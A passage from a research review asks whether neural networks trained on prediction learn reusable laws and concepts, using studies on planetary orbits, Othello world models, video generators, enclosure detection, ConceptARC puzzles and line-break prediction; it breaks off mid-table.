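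The largest model in the reply's fixed-computation tests had fewer than a billion weights, while Lee and colleagues found gains that grew with model size up to 3 billion weights on one collection of text. Stern and colleagues also mention a separate study that reproduced the bracket result under its original conditions but did not find it consistently across other model sizes, languages and ways of splitting text into tokens. Another recent, larger-scale study reports better test scores after training on artificial data but does not claim better prediction of text.

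### Operations, starting points or concepts

Stern and colleagues found that models mostly lost what they had learned from artificial data as they trained on text. If the artificial data had taught a reusable operation, the models should have kept it. Mixing the artificial data in throughout training preserved their ability to track brackets or infer rules, but did not significantly improve their prediction of text.

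Average prediction error may be too coarse to show the benefit of unrelated training data. Predicting most words in a text depends on vocabulary and local grammar, and only a few words require remembering a list in the right order. Shinnick and colleagues' stack model beat their queue model on questions with several dependent steps, but the two predicted text about equally well. The difference on those questions remains the best evidence for a reusable operation, because a better scale of the initial weights would have helped both models. Repeating the experiment with Stern and colleagues' improved initialisation would show whether the difference persists.

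There is stronger and more general evidence that pretraining gives a network a better starting point. The gains depend on how the network trained from scratch is initialised, and in the best-controlled tests they shrink as the amount of target data grows. The starting point can be useful even if it has nothing to do with the structure of the source data. Yu and Guth, for example, found that pretraining on noise sped up memorisation.

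None of this is evidence for concepts such as rotation or being inside. Copying, as in the time-series forecasters, is a procedure that needs no variable for anything in the world. Brackets are a less clear case, because the number still open is a variable, and it keeps its meaning if letters replace the brackets. English has a similar variable, the number of clauses a sentence has begun but not finished.

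An experimenter could test whether a network uses the same variable for brackets and English, which an improvement in perplexity can't show. They would train a network on brackets and then on text, and find the direction that encodes the number of open brackets. They would then remove that direction while the network processes sentences such as "The keys that the man who left dropped are here", where "are" has to agree with "keys" across two nested clauses. If the network started to choose "is" more often, and removing random directions had no such effect, that would show that the network uses the bracket variable to process English.

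## Does accurate prediction show that a network has learned the law behind the data?

In the early seventeenth century, the astronomer Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted the positions of the planets very accurately, but they did not apply to falling stones or the tides. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that acts between any two masses,

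F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where *r* is the distance between them and G is a constant. This law covers stones and tides as well as planets. Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force give the same positions for a planet, so a low prediction error can't show which of the two a network has learned.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues therefore gave pretrained networks new tasks that depend on the law and examined what the networks learned from a few examples.

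### The inductive bias probe

A *world model*, as Vafa and colleagues use the term, is a set of possible states and a rule that assigns each input to one of them. In a board game, the input could be the list of moves so far and the state the position on the board. Their test, the *inductive bias probe*, doesn't read activations as a linear probe does. It has four steps:

1. Invent a task by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1.
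2. Fine-tune a copy of the pretrained network on a few inputs with their labels.
3. Record the network's answers for other inputs.
4. Start again from the pretrained weights with new random labels, 100 times in all.

Two scores summarise the answers: how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer, and how often two inputs in different states get different answers. The reasoning comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which implies that every learner must favour some functions over others. A network that has learned a world model should favour functions of that model's states.

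Suppose a walker starts at position 1 on a line with only two positions. The test inputs are "right, left" and "stay, stay", which end at position 1, and "right, stay" and "stay, right", which end at position 2. The two positions can be labelled in four ways: 0 and 0, 0 and 1, 1 and 0, or 1 and 1. The table gives the scores of three imaginary learners over all four labellings.

| Learner | Same position, same answer | Different positions, different answers |
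|---|---|---|
| Goes by position | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goes by the last move | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Always answers 0 | 1 | 0 |

The second learner treats "stay" like "left", so it gives "right, stay" the label of position 1 even though the walker is at position 2. The third learner shows why one score isn't enough. Even the first learner gets only 0.5 on the second score, because half the labellings give both positions the same label. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

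### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For the planets, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which made each position a pair of "words", and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It predicted the orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that each planet doesn't move.

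They then ran a version of the probe for continuous states, in which the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

Two further tests concerned force directly. In one, they fine-tuned the network on the planets of our own solar system, with the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. In the other, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They then applied *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. Each sample gave a different formula, such as

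- F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁));
- F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁).

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. Vafa and colleagues also gave the true states to a simple method that copies the answers of the most similar known cases. The procedure that had produced the five formulas then recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

They say the network behaves as if it applied a different law to each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network, which computes one fixed function. The formulas are better evidence that no simple law fits the network's predictions than that the network contains five laws.

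The comparison with the simple method is also not quite fair, because only the simple method received the masses. The force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, but a light planet's mass hardly affects its orbit, so the network couldn't infer that mass from the positions. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues included two known forces from every test system in the fine-tuning data. For our solar system, they also scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses. The network then only had to learn that the force points at the sun and weakens with the square of the distance. Its failure to do so is the clearest evidence that it had not learned Newton's law in a reusable form.

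They also gave three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other times were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared often in their training text. The test covered only five solar systems, and newer models may do better.

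### Board positions inside a network for Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to a walk along a line with two to five positions and to the board game Othello. In Othello, players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a player flips any row of the opponent's discs trapped between two of their own. The networks received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next move. The table gives the scores for transformers.

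| Task | Training | Same state, same answer | Different states, different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line with five positions | From scratch | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| Line with five positions | Pretrained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Othello | From scratch | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Othello | Pretrained on moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The pretrained transformer's top prediction was a legal move every time on the line and 99.9% of the time in Othello. Yet pretraining on Othello did not raise the transformer's first score, and it lowered the second score in all five types of network tested. On the line, all five scored well when there were few positions and worse as the number grew, and the transformer consistently scored lowest.

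Earlier experiments on Othello had seemed to show the opposite. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, and only 0.01% of its top predictions were illegal. It could not simply have memorised games, because when they removed every game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings from the training data, the error on ordinary games was still only 0.02%.

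Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the transformer's activations. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes that were small neural networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 26% when the transformer was untrained. To test whether the transformer used this information, they changed its activations until the probe classified one disc as the other colour. The transformer's predictions then had an average of 0.12 missing or extra moves per position relative to the legal moves on the altered board, against 2.68 without the change. The edits worked equally well for boards that no legal game can reach.

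Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, explained why linear probes for disc colour had failed. The network represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the players alternate, a direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next, so no single direction can mean black throughout. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right 99.6% of the time. Adding one of these directions to the activations changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier, more complicated edits. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for the board succeeds even in a single-layer network.

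### A board that is readable but not reused

The earlier experiments show that the board can be read from the network's activations and that the network uses it to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network also uses the board when it learns another task.

Accurate prediction may not show that a network has learned the law behind the data, partly because predicting legal moves doesn't require knowing the whole board. Two boards can differ in several discs and allow exactly the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the board, the networks often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the true one. In the inductive bias probe, pretrained networks also distinguished boards less well when their legal moves were the same. For the transformer, the second score was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different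 legal moves.

Nanda and colleagues found another sign of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, their network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in late positions, which suggests that several mechanisms operate side by side. But Vafa and colleagues ran their probe on openings of at most ten moves, so late-game shortcuts can't explain the low scores.

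The task itself may partly explain these results. Assigning each board a random label is an unusual function, because turning over one disc can change the label. A network that represents the board square by square tends to give similar answers for boards that differ in one disc, which counts as a failure under the second score. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models (2025)* treats the readable, editable board as evidence of an internal model, and a low score for random labels doesn't refute that.

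More natural tasks gave a better result. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to judge whether a board held more black or more white discs. The transformer trained from scratch was right 75.4% of the time and the pretrained one 95.6%, so pretraining removed about 82% of the error. It also helped on two other tasks, which asked where on the board the black discs were. The researchers emphasise that networks with better probe scores did better on these tasks, but they compared only a few networks. The large gain from pretraining is at least as important, because it shows that learning to predict moves helped the networks learn other properties of the board, even though it did not make them treat each board as a distinct state.

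### Three changes that make forces appear

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the network for planets failed because of how Vafa and colleagues had built and trained it. Liu's team made three changes.

The first was to use ordinary coordinates instead of bins. Each bin starts with its own random list of numbers, so at first the network has no information about which bins are neighbours. In Vafa and colleagues' network, a linear probe accounted for only 86% of the variation in the bins' true coordinates (an R² of 0.86). Many points on a circular orbit were therefore scattered in the network's representation, and a network that misplaces points can't calculate distances accurately. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found that when the number of bins doubled, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

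The second change added random noise to the earlier positions during training. Without noise, small errors accumulated when the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins for every amount of data tested.

These two changes produced accurate orbits but not an accurate representation of force. For that, Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions. Under Newton's law, these are enough:

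next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + **a**Δt²

Here Δt is the time between positions and **a** is the acceleration towards the sun. Suppose the planet is at (1, 0) and was at (0.980, −0.199) one step earlier. If Δt is 0.2 and the acceleration is (−1, 0), the next position is (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which lies on the same circle. With a hundred positions, the network can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

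| Positions the network can use | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The R² values come from linear probes on the networks' activations. Liu and colleagues did not edit the representation of force or run the inductive bias probe. A network given only two positions almost has to compute something like acceleration to predict well, so it probably uses the force. But the experiment doesn't show that it would learn a new task about force more easily than Vafa and colleagues' network did.

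The ellipse's length, width and orientation are also abstract variables rather than surface statistics. They describe any orbit around the sun, whatever the form of the data, but they don't apply to motions that aren't orbits.

The data and the training objective can't explain the change from ellipses to forces, because Liu and colleagues kept both the same while varying the number of positions. Networks with more positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating a force from two points. Training that rewards only accurate prediction therefore still favours Kepler's solution whenever the network has enough of the orbit to find it. Restricting the network to two positions leads it to learn forces instead, but makes its predictions somewhat less accurate.

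It also builds in part of the answer, because someone has to know or guess that the next position depends on only the last two. This was true in Liu and colleagues' data because every planet orbited a sun of the same mass. In the data of Vafa and colleagues, the mass of the sun varied tenfold, so the network would need at least three positions to work out how strongly the sun pulls.

### Video generators and moving balls

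Developers of video generators also hope that their systems will learn physical laws by training on prediction, and some describe these systems as simulators of the world. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated videos of coloured shapes. In one experiment, a ball moved in a straight line at constant speed. The network received three frames, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

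Constant speed is about the simplest law a network could learn. A network with 310 million weights, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 for sizes and speeds within the training range, barely above the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, the error was 0.427, and larger networks and more videos did not reliably reduce it. Networks in Chu and colleagues' physics benchmark failed similarly on new time steps.

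Kang and colleagues argue that the networks imitated the most similar training video. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a network could make a slow ball reverse direction partway through, apparently because the fast balls were its closest examples. A network trained on red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball. In comparisons between pairs of properties, the networks matched training videos by colour first, then size, then speed, then shape.

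The results were better when the test combined familiar objects in new ways. Each video showed four of eight kinds of object falling and colliding, which allows 70 combinations. As the training data grew from 6 combinations to 60, the share of generated videos that were implausible fell from 67% to 10% for unseen combinations. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, so variety alone may not explain the improvement.

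Commercial generators are far larger and train on real footage, but their videos still break simple laws. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoided the problem of measuring absolute speeds in a generated video by comparing two objects in the same scene. For example, two blocks with different masses should slide down identical ramps in the same time. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that should be equal, the score is

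S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

If the blocks take 2 and 3 seconds, S = 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. A few tests, such as which of two balls lands farther away, are scored only on whether the order is right. Across eight kinds of motion, none of six generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, averaged above 0.42, though all scored about 0.8 on a standard test of visual quality. Larger networks did no better. Thozhiyoor and colleagues had already removed videos with grossly wrong motion, such as a dropped ball that doesn't fall, so the scores may overstate how well the generators do. *Apple-π (2026)* found that generators do worse when one law takes over from another, as when a falling object collides, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

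### A lamp in an earthquake

A network may generate a wrong video because it hasn't learned the law, or because it misjudged the starting state, for instance by treating a falling object as a resting one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*. They fine-tuned six pretrained video generators on 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The generators received the ceiling's movement as an input, but the training objective did not penalize breaking physical laws.

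Before fine-tuning, none of the six could produce a normal swing. Afterwards, all six made the lamp swing most strongly when the ceiling moved at the lamp's natural rhythm, and five kept it on the correct arc. The most demanding test concerned how long a swing takes. For small swings, the time is nearly the same whatever the size, but larger swings take longer:

T ≈ T₀ (1 + θ²/16),

where T₀ is the time for a very small swing and θ is the largest angle, in radians. Between 10 and 60 degrees, the time increases by about 7%. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the lamp's squared movement in the training videos, so a network could ignore it and still have a low error.

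The researchers released the lamp from various angles with the ceiling still. In training, the lamp had always started at rest and the ceiling had always moved. Five of the six networks reproduced the longer swings when given two seconds of earlier motion. Only one did so from a single frame, and not on every attempt. With that one frame, the Hunyuan network left the lamp hanging motionless at 60 degrees, but it predicted the swing correctly when given the earlier frames. The single-frame test alone would have suggested that Hunyuan had not learned the law, when it had failed to work out the lamp's state.

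The networks also responded to changes that were not in their training data. When the researchers halved, replaced or stopped the earthquake halfway through, five of the six networks followed at least 53 of 63 changes accurately. Wan, the generator with the lowest overall error in the lamp's position, made a lamp in a real photograph swing in time with the equation of motion, although its fine-tuning data contained only computer-generated lamps.

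These results conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, but the experiments differed in several ways. Kang and colleagues trained smaller networks from scratch and tested them on speeds far from those in the training data, while the lamp networks were pretrained extensively on video and received the force as an input. Nobody has varied these factors separately, and the lamp experiment had no network trained from scratch, so it is unclear how much the pretraining contributed.

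The lamp experiment also doesn't establish whether the networks represent gravity as a variable. Li, Wang and colleagues count a law as learned if the generated motion obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the network. A network could meet that standard by learning only how hanging objects swing, much as Kepler's laws describe only how planets orbit. To show that they had learned something closer to Newton's law, the fine-tuned networks would have to learn another motion under gravity, such as the path of a thrown ball, from fewer examples than the same networks would need without the lamp training.

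## Do networks learn "boundary" and "inside" in a form they can reuse?

Enclosure is easier to test than gravity because there is an exact answer to whether a point lies inside a closed curve. That answer depends on the whole curve and not on its style, so an experimenter can train a network on one kind of curve and test it on another, knowing that the same rule is correct for both.

### An odd number of crossings

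You can tell whether a point is inside the curve by drawing a straight line from it to the edge of the picture and counting how often the line crosses the curve. Each crossing leads from inside to outside or back, and the line always ends outside, so the point is inside if the count is odd and outside if it is even. Touching the curve without changing sides doesn't count as a crossing.

Villalobos, Štih and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?*, turn this rule into arithmetic on pixels. They take the row of pixels from the point to the right-hand edge, compare it with the row just below, and count the columns in which both pixels belong to the curve. That count is odd exactly when the number of crossings is odd. Suppose the curve runs along the upper row for four pixels (1 means that a pixel is on the curve):

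| Upper row | Lower row | Columns with two 1s | What the curve does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1111 | 1000 | 1 | Comes from below and leaves upwards: a crossing |
| 1111 | 1001 | 2 | Comes from below and goes back down: no crossing |
| 1111 | 0000 | 0 | Comes from above and goes back up: no crossing |

A second method resembles the fill tool in a drawing program:

1. Mark the edge of the picture as outside.
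2. Mark all neighbours of outside pixels as outside.
3. Remove the mark from any pixel on the curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes. The unmarked pixels that are not on the curve are inside.

Villalobos and colleagues proved that networks of practical size can carry out either method perfectly for every curve, so if such networks fail to learn enclosure, their size is not the reason. A *feed-forward* network, which passes the picture once through a fixed series of layers, can count crossings. A *recurrent* network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, can do the colouring, using only a pixel and its immediate neighbours at each step.

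### From polygons and spirals to notched rectangles

The researchers generated three families of curves: polygons around a central point, spirals, and rectangles with notches cut into them. They trained networks on 95,000 pictures per family and counted a picture as correct only if the network classified every pixel correctly. The best networks got almost every new picture from the family they had trained on right. The networks can't have memorised the curves, because there are more than 10⁴⁷ possible curves even in a 32-by-32-pixel picture.

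The same networks failed on the other families of curves. Those trained on polygons with few corners failed even on polygons with more corners. In one feed-forward network, some units responded to closely spaced parallel lines and others to the gap in the middle of a spiral. Such features help identify the inside of familiar curves, but they only capture surface statistics of the training family.

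Training on more kinds of curves did not reliably help. One standard network for medical images did better on notched rectangles after training on polygons alone than after training on polygons and spirals. Pretraining on photographs helped only with the kinds of curves used in retraining. Villalobos and colleagues retrained the last layer of DeepLabv3+, a network that outlines objects in photographs, on polygons and spirals. It then got 36.6% of new polygons and spirals right, but only 2.2% of notched rectangles. The same architecture trained from scratch got no pictures right.

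Training on smaller pictures improved transfer to new families of curves, but only for recurrent networks. In a large picture, a recurrent network must repeat its step many times to produce an answer, which makes it hard to trace an error back through the repetitions during training. Villalobos and colleagues trained two recurrent networks on randomly wandering curves in pictures of 18 by 18 or 14 by 14 pixels, then ran them for more steps on pictures of 42 by 42. Both got at least 80% of the pictures right in each of the three families, none of which they had trained on. When trained on the same kind of curve at full size, they got less than 40% of the spirals and notched rectangles right.

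The activations showed why. The outside region spread inwards step by step from the edge of the picture and stopped at the curve, as in the colouring method. Nobody had programmed this routine, although one of the two networks was given the first step, with the edge already marked as outside.

This is good evidence for an abstract variable. The mark for "outside" means the same thing whatever the shape of the curve, and the network uses it, because the marks become its answer. But this is near transfer, since every picture shows a single closed curve on a plain background. The result also depended on the training method. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' network represented forces only when they limited it to two positions.

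### Nested curves and vision-language models

Later tests have used large models that accept both pictures and text. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on three types of artificial image, which differ in how their regions connect and enclose one another. The question was always the same and had five options, two of which were never correct. Random guessing would score 20%, or 33% if a model ruled out those two. On the easiest level, the models scored between 12% and 33%.

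A newer test, *CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026), gave better but uneven results. It has 756 pictures of closed curves that never cross, and models must list which region lies directly inside which. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, got the whole list right in 71.1% of its answers on the easy pictures and 28.7% on the hard ones, which include mazes and crowded scenes.

Much of the difficulty is finding all the regions. On the hard pictures, Gemini gave the right number of regions only 44.5% of the time. When the number was right, it also got the nesting right for about two thirds of the hard pictures and about nine tenths of the easy ones. The limit on how much a model can write before answering also matters. Qwen3-VL-8B, a smaller model, rose from 2.8% to 21.7% on the easy pictures when this limit was doubled.

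Mohseni and colleagues then trained this smaller model on 210 easy pictures. Its score on other easy pictures rose from 21.7% to 31.7%, but its score on hard ones rose only from 7.9% to 9.0%, a difference of five pictures out of 456. It is hard to tell whether the model learned something that works only for simple drawings, because the training reward checked which regions share a border but not which region is outermost. When one curve is inside another, the ring between them borders both the outside and the centre. When two curves are side by side, the outside borders the interior of each. In both pictures, one region borders two others that don't border each other, so the reward treated the pictures as identical, and the model could earn it without telling inside from outside. Mohseni and colleagues corrected the scoring for their final results, but only after training the model with the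 flawed reward.

### Puzzles built around concepts

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, tests a much wider range of concepts. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) argues that many of these tasks may be too difficult to show where progress is possible. ConceptARC therefore uses easier tasks and groups them by concept, with ten tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". A solver that has a concept should solve most of its ten tasks. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) summarises results in which people got 91% right, the winning program from an earlier ARC competition 52%, and GPT-4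 25%.

Newer language models do better on average. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested eight openly available ones, which averaged 54% on ConceptARC. The benchmark's tasks have been public since 2023, so some of the models may have seen them in training. The scores also don't show whether a model uses the same concept from one puzzle to the next.

To study this, Mondorf and colleagues built a program that generates new tasks. It assembles each task from three parts:

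- a *layout*, such as a hollow yellow rectangle with red cells in and around it;
- a *selector*, such as "the cells inside the rectangle";
- an *action*, such as "colour them green".

These three parts make a task about inside and outside. Replacing the selector with "the cells above the rectangle" turns it into a task about above and below, with the same action. Mondorf and colleagues generated 100 tasks per concept, each with three worked examples and ten test grids, and checked them by hand.

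They gave the new tasks to the same eight language models, which received the grids as rows of text and averaged 31%. They also trained a small network called VARC from scratch on the three examples of every task. The table shows, for half of the concepts, the percentage of test grids that each got exactly right.

| Concept | Qwen3.5-27B | Gemma-4-31B | VARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 83.3 | 80.0 | 16.7 |
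| Extend to boundary | 80.7 | 76.9 | 33.0 |
| Above and below | 73.4 | 75.3 | 37.1 |
| Move to boundary | 68.5 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Inside and outside | 58.0 | 61.3 | 38.5 |
| Order | 40.3 | 28.3 | 0.1 |
| Same and different | 36.3 | 44.1 | 12.6 |
| Count | 33.3 | 27.5 | 5.3 |

Qwen did well on position and poorly on comparing or counting objects. It scored below its 63.5% average on "inside and outside", which was VARC's best concept. VARC processes patches of the grid rather than rows of text, which may make enclosure easier to detect.

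### The intended rule or another one

A correct grid doesn't prove that the solver found the intended rule. If the enclosed cell is also the leftmost cell in every example, "colour the leftmost cell" works just as well as "colour the cell inside". *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) describes a ConceptARC test in which o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 had to state their rule in words as well as produce the grid. The stated rule can reveal when a correct grid was based on the wrong rule, or an incorrect grid on the right one, but a model may not have used the rule it stated to produce its grid.

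The ten test grids measure performance without relying on a model's self-reports. Qwen solved at least one of the ten grids in 93.2% of tasks, but all ten in only 23.2%. Mondorf and colleagues conclude that models struggle to apply a rule consistently. The tasks are mostly sound, since in 68.9% of them each test grid was solved by at least one model.

Neither percentage directly measures how often Qwen found the rule. If its successes were spread evenly across tasks, it would solve all ten grids in about 1% of them (0.635¹⁰). The 23% it achieved shows that it has a reliable method for some tasks and not for others. However, a single wrong cell makes a grid count as wrong, so a model that always knew the rule but slipped on one grid in ten would get all ten right in only 35% of tasks. The pattern of errors would help to distinguish slips from wrong rules, because slips should occur at random,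 while a wrong rule should fail on the grids where it gives a different answer from the right one.

A shortage of examples explains much of VARC's failure. With three examples per task, it solved all ten grids in 2% of tasks. With 24, it did so in 58.3%, more than any of the language models, although it has only about 18 million weights. More examples rule out more of the rules that fit only by accident. But VARC learned each task separately during training, so its success doesn't show that it could apply "inside" to a task it had never trained on.

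### Grouped by action

Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations after the third example, when a model has seen enough to infer the rule. They took a task, a second task with the same label and a third with a different label, and checked whether the first was closer to the second than to the third. Guessing would give 50%. The label could be the concept, or any of the three parts of the task:

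| Label | Qwen3.5-27B, layer 39 | VARC |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 73.4% | 86.2% |
| Concept | 64.5% | 70.8% |
| Layout | 62.5% | 57.1% |
| Selector | 57.7% | 54.8% |

Tasks were therefore grouped most strongly by what the solver has to do, such as recolour, remove or move something. Appearance explains only part of this. Among tasks whose grids looked similar, the score for actions in Qwen was 71.6%, down from 73.4% without that restriction. A simple list of visual features scored about 60% under the same restriction.

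"Inside" is part of the selector, which had the lowest score. This suggests that a task about recolouring enclosed cells is represented more like other recolouring tasks than like other tasks about enclosure. But the information can be present despite a low score. In VARC, tasks that expand the edges of objects formed one group, and within it, tasks about objects inside a region were separate from tasks about objects outside. "Inside" may be represented separately for each action, or in the same way across all of them.

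Bernardi and colleagues' test would distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter would train a linear probe to tell "inside" from "outside" on recolouring tasks, then test it on removal tasks. If the probe still worked, the network would represent "inside" in a form it could reuse in another task. Mondorf and colleagues' evidence is also only correlational, as they acknowledge, because they did not change the activations to see whether the answers changed.

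### Objects or maps of features

The way the input describes the scene may also affect whether a network can reuse a rule. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Learning and Conceptual Transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules*, studied this in a game with nine objects on a six-by-six board and a bucket at each corner. A hidden rule determines which objects can go into which bucket, for example "red objects go into the first bucket". The network has to work out the rule by trying moves and learning only whether the game accepts them.

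The researchers trained the same kind of network with two descriptions of the board. The feature-based input has a separate map for each colour and each shape, so a red square is marked on both the red map and the square map. The object-based input is a list with one entry per object, giving its colour, shape and position. Both contain the same information, but a network given the feature-based input has to learn that the two marks belong to one object.

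They measured transfer by the ratio

T = M_transfer / M_baseline,

where M is the median number of moves before the network starts a run of ten correct ones. M_transfer is for a network that has already learned other rules, and M_baseline is for a network trained from scratch. If a network needs 2,000 moves from scratch and 400 after practice (invented numbers), T is 0.2. Values below 1 mean faster learning, and values above 1 mean negative transfer.

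With object-based input, learning transferred between rules in the same family. Learning to sort by shape sped up learning to sort by colour, and learning to fill the buckets in one order helped with learning another order. Practice with a rule from a different family often slowed learning. With feature-based input, the results were erratic. Some networks that had learned to fill the buckets clockwise took longer to learn the same rule again than networks trained from scratch. These networks almost certainly had the relevant concept already, so a T above 1 can reflect a poor starting point for further training as well as a missing concept.

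Mathew and colleagues then combined two rules into one. For a rule that combined reading order with nearness to a bucket, practice with both parts gave a T of about 0.2 with object-based input and close to 1 with feature-based input. They conclude that the object-based network learns stronger abstractions.

Their other results complicate that conclusion. For a combination of colour and bucket order, practice with both parts gave a T of about 0.5 with object-based input, while practice with the colour rule alone gave 0.13 with feature-based input. T compares each network only with its own performance from scratch. For the feature-based network, rules about position are among the easiest and rules about colour are harder. In these two cases, the gain was larger where the rule had been harder to learn from scratch. Some practice with unrelated rules also helped the object-based network with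 reading order and nearness, which shared concepts alone would not explain.

The feature-based network clearly depended on the raw form of its input. When the researchers trained it with objects on only half of the squares, arranged like the white squares of a chessboard, its error rate was typically 25% to 35%. When they also placed objects on the other squares, the error rate rose to between 55% and 75% for most rules, even though a rule about colour should not depend on which squares the objects occupy.

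### The end of a line

A boundary can also exist in a sequence. To predict the next word in text with a fixed line width, a language model has to detect when a line is full. Suppose the width is 60 characters, the line has 52 so far, and the next word is "boundary". With a space, the word needs nine characters, so it doesn't fit and the model should predict a line break. The input doesn't state these numbers. The model receives text in chunks of varying length, so it has to add up their lengths and infer the width from earlier lines.

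*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. The model represents the number of characters so far in the line as a position along a curve in activation space. It represents the line width in a similar way, and some of its attention components compare the two and respond when the end of the line is near. When the researchers altered the character count in the activations, the model's prediction of a line break changed too, so the model uses the count to make that prediction.

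The distance to the end of the line is abstract in one respect, because it means the same thing whatever the text's subject or line width. But the count lies along a curve rather than in the single direction that a concept is often assumed to have. Adding the same vector repeatedly would therefore soon push the activations off the curve, and a linear probe could miss part of the structure.

### One boundary or several

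These experiments concern three kinds of boundary: a curve that encloses a region, the edge of a grid, and the end of a line. A network could handle all three with separate mechanisms. The ConceptARC scores suggest that at least the first two require different skills. Qwen was 22.7 percentage points better at extending lines to a boundary than at "inside and outside", whereas VARC was 5.5 points worse at extending lines. But the tasks also differ in the actions they require, so the scores don't show whether the networks use the same variable for both.

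If the three share anything, it may be the operation of continuing until something blocks the way. The colouring routine spreads until it meets the curve, a coloured line grows until it reaches the edge, and text continues until the next word doesn't fit. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the finding that networks group tasks by action more than by concept. Enclosure also requires the whole curve to be closed, which has no counterpart in the other two.

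A language model allows a direct test, since it receives both lines of text and the rows of a grid as sequences of characters. An experimenter could find the activations that encode the distance to the end of a line of text, then remove them while the model extends a coloured line to the edge of a grid. If the model stopped too early or too late, and removing an equally large random part of the activations had no such effect, the model would be using one variable for both boundaries. Repeating the test on "inside and outside" tasks would show whether the model also uses that variable for enclosure.

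## Are concepts shared across languages, media and separately trained networks?

Shared concepts are easiest to find in language models, because their training text already names them. People use the word "flow" for water, heat, traffic and money, and textbooks explain one of these by comparing it with another. A physics simulator such as Walrus is trained without these words and comparisons. Shared concepts in a language model are therefore weaker evidence that the network itself learned to abstract, since people did much of the abstracting and wrote down the result.

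### The opposite of "small"

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, to break the model's computations into features, then traced which features led to the answer. Features for small size, opposites and large size contributed to the answer in all three languages, while others tracked the prompt's language. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three.

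To test whether the model uses these features, the researchers replaced one group at a time:

| Features removed | Features put in | Output |
|---|---|---|
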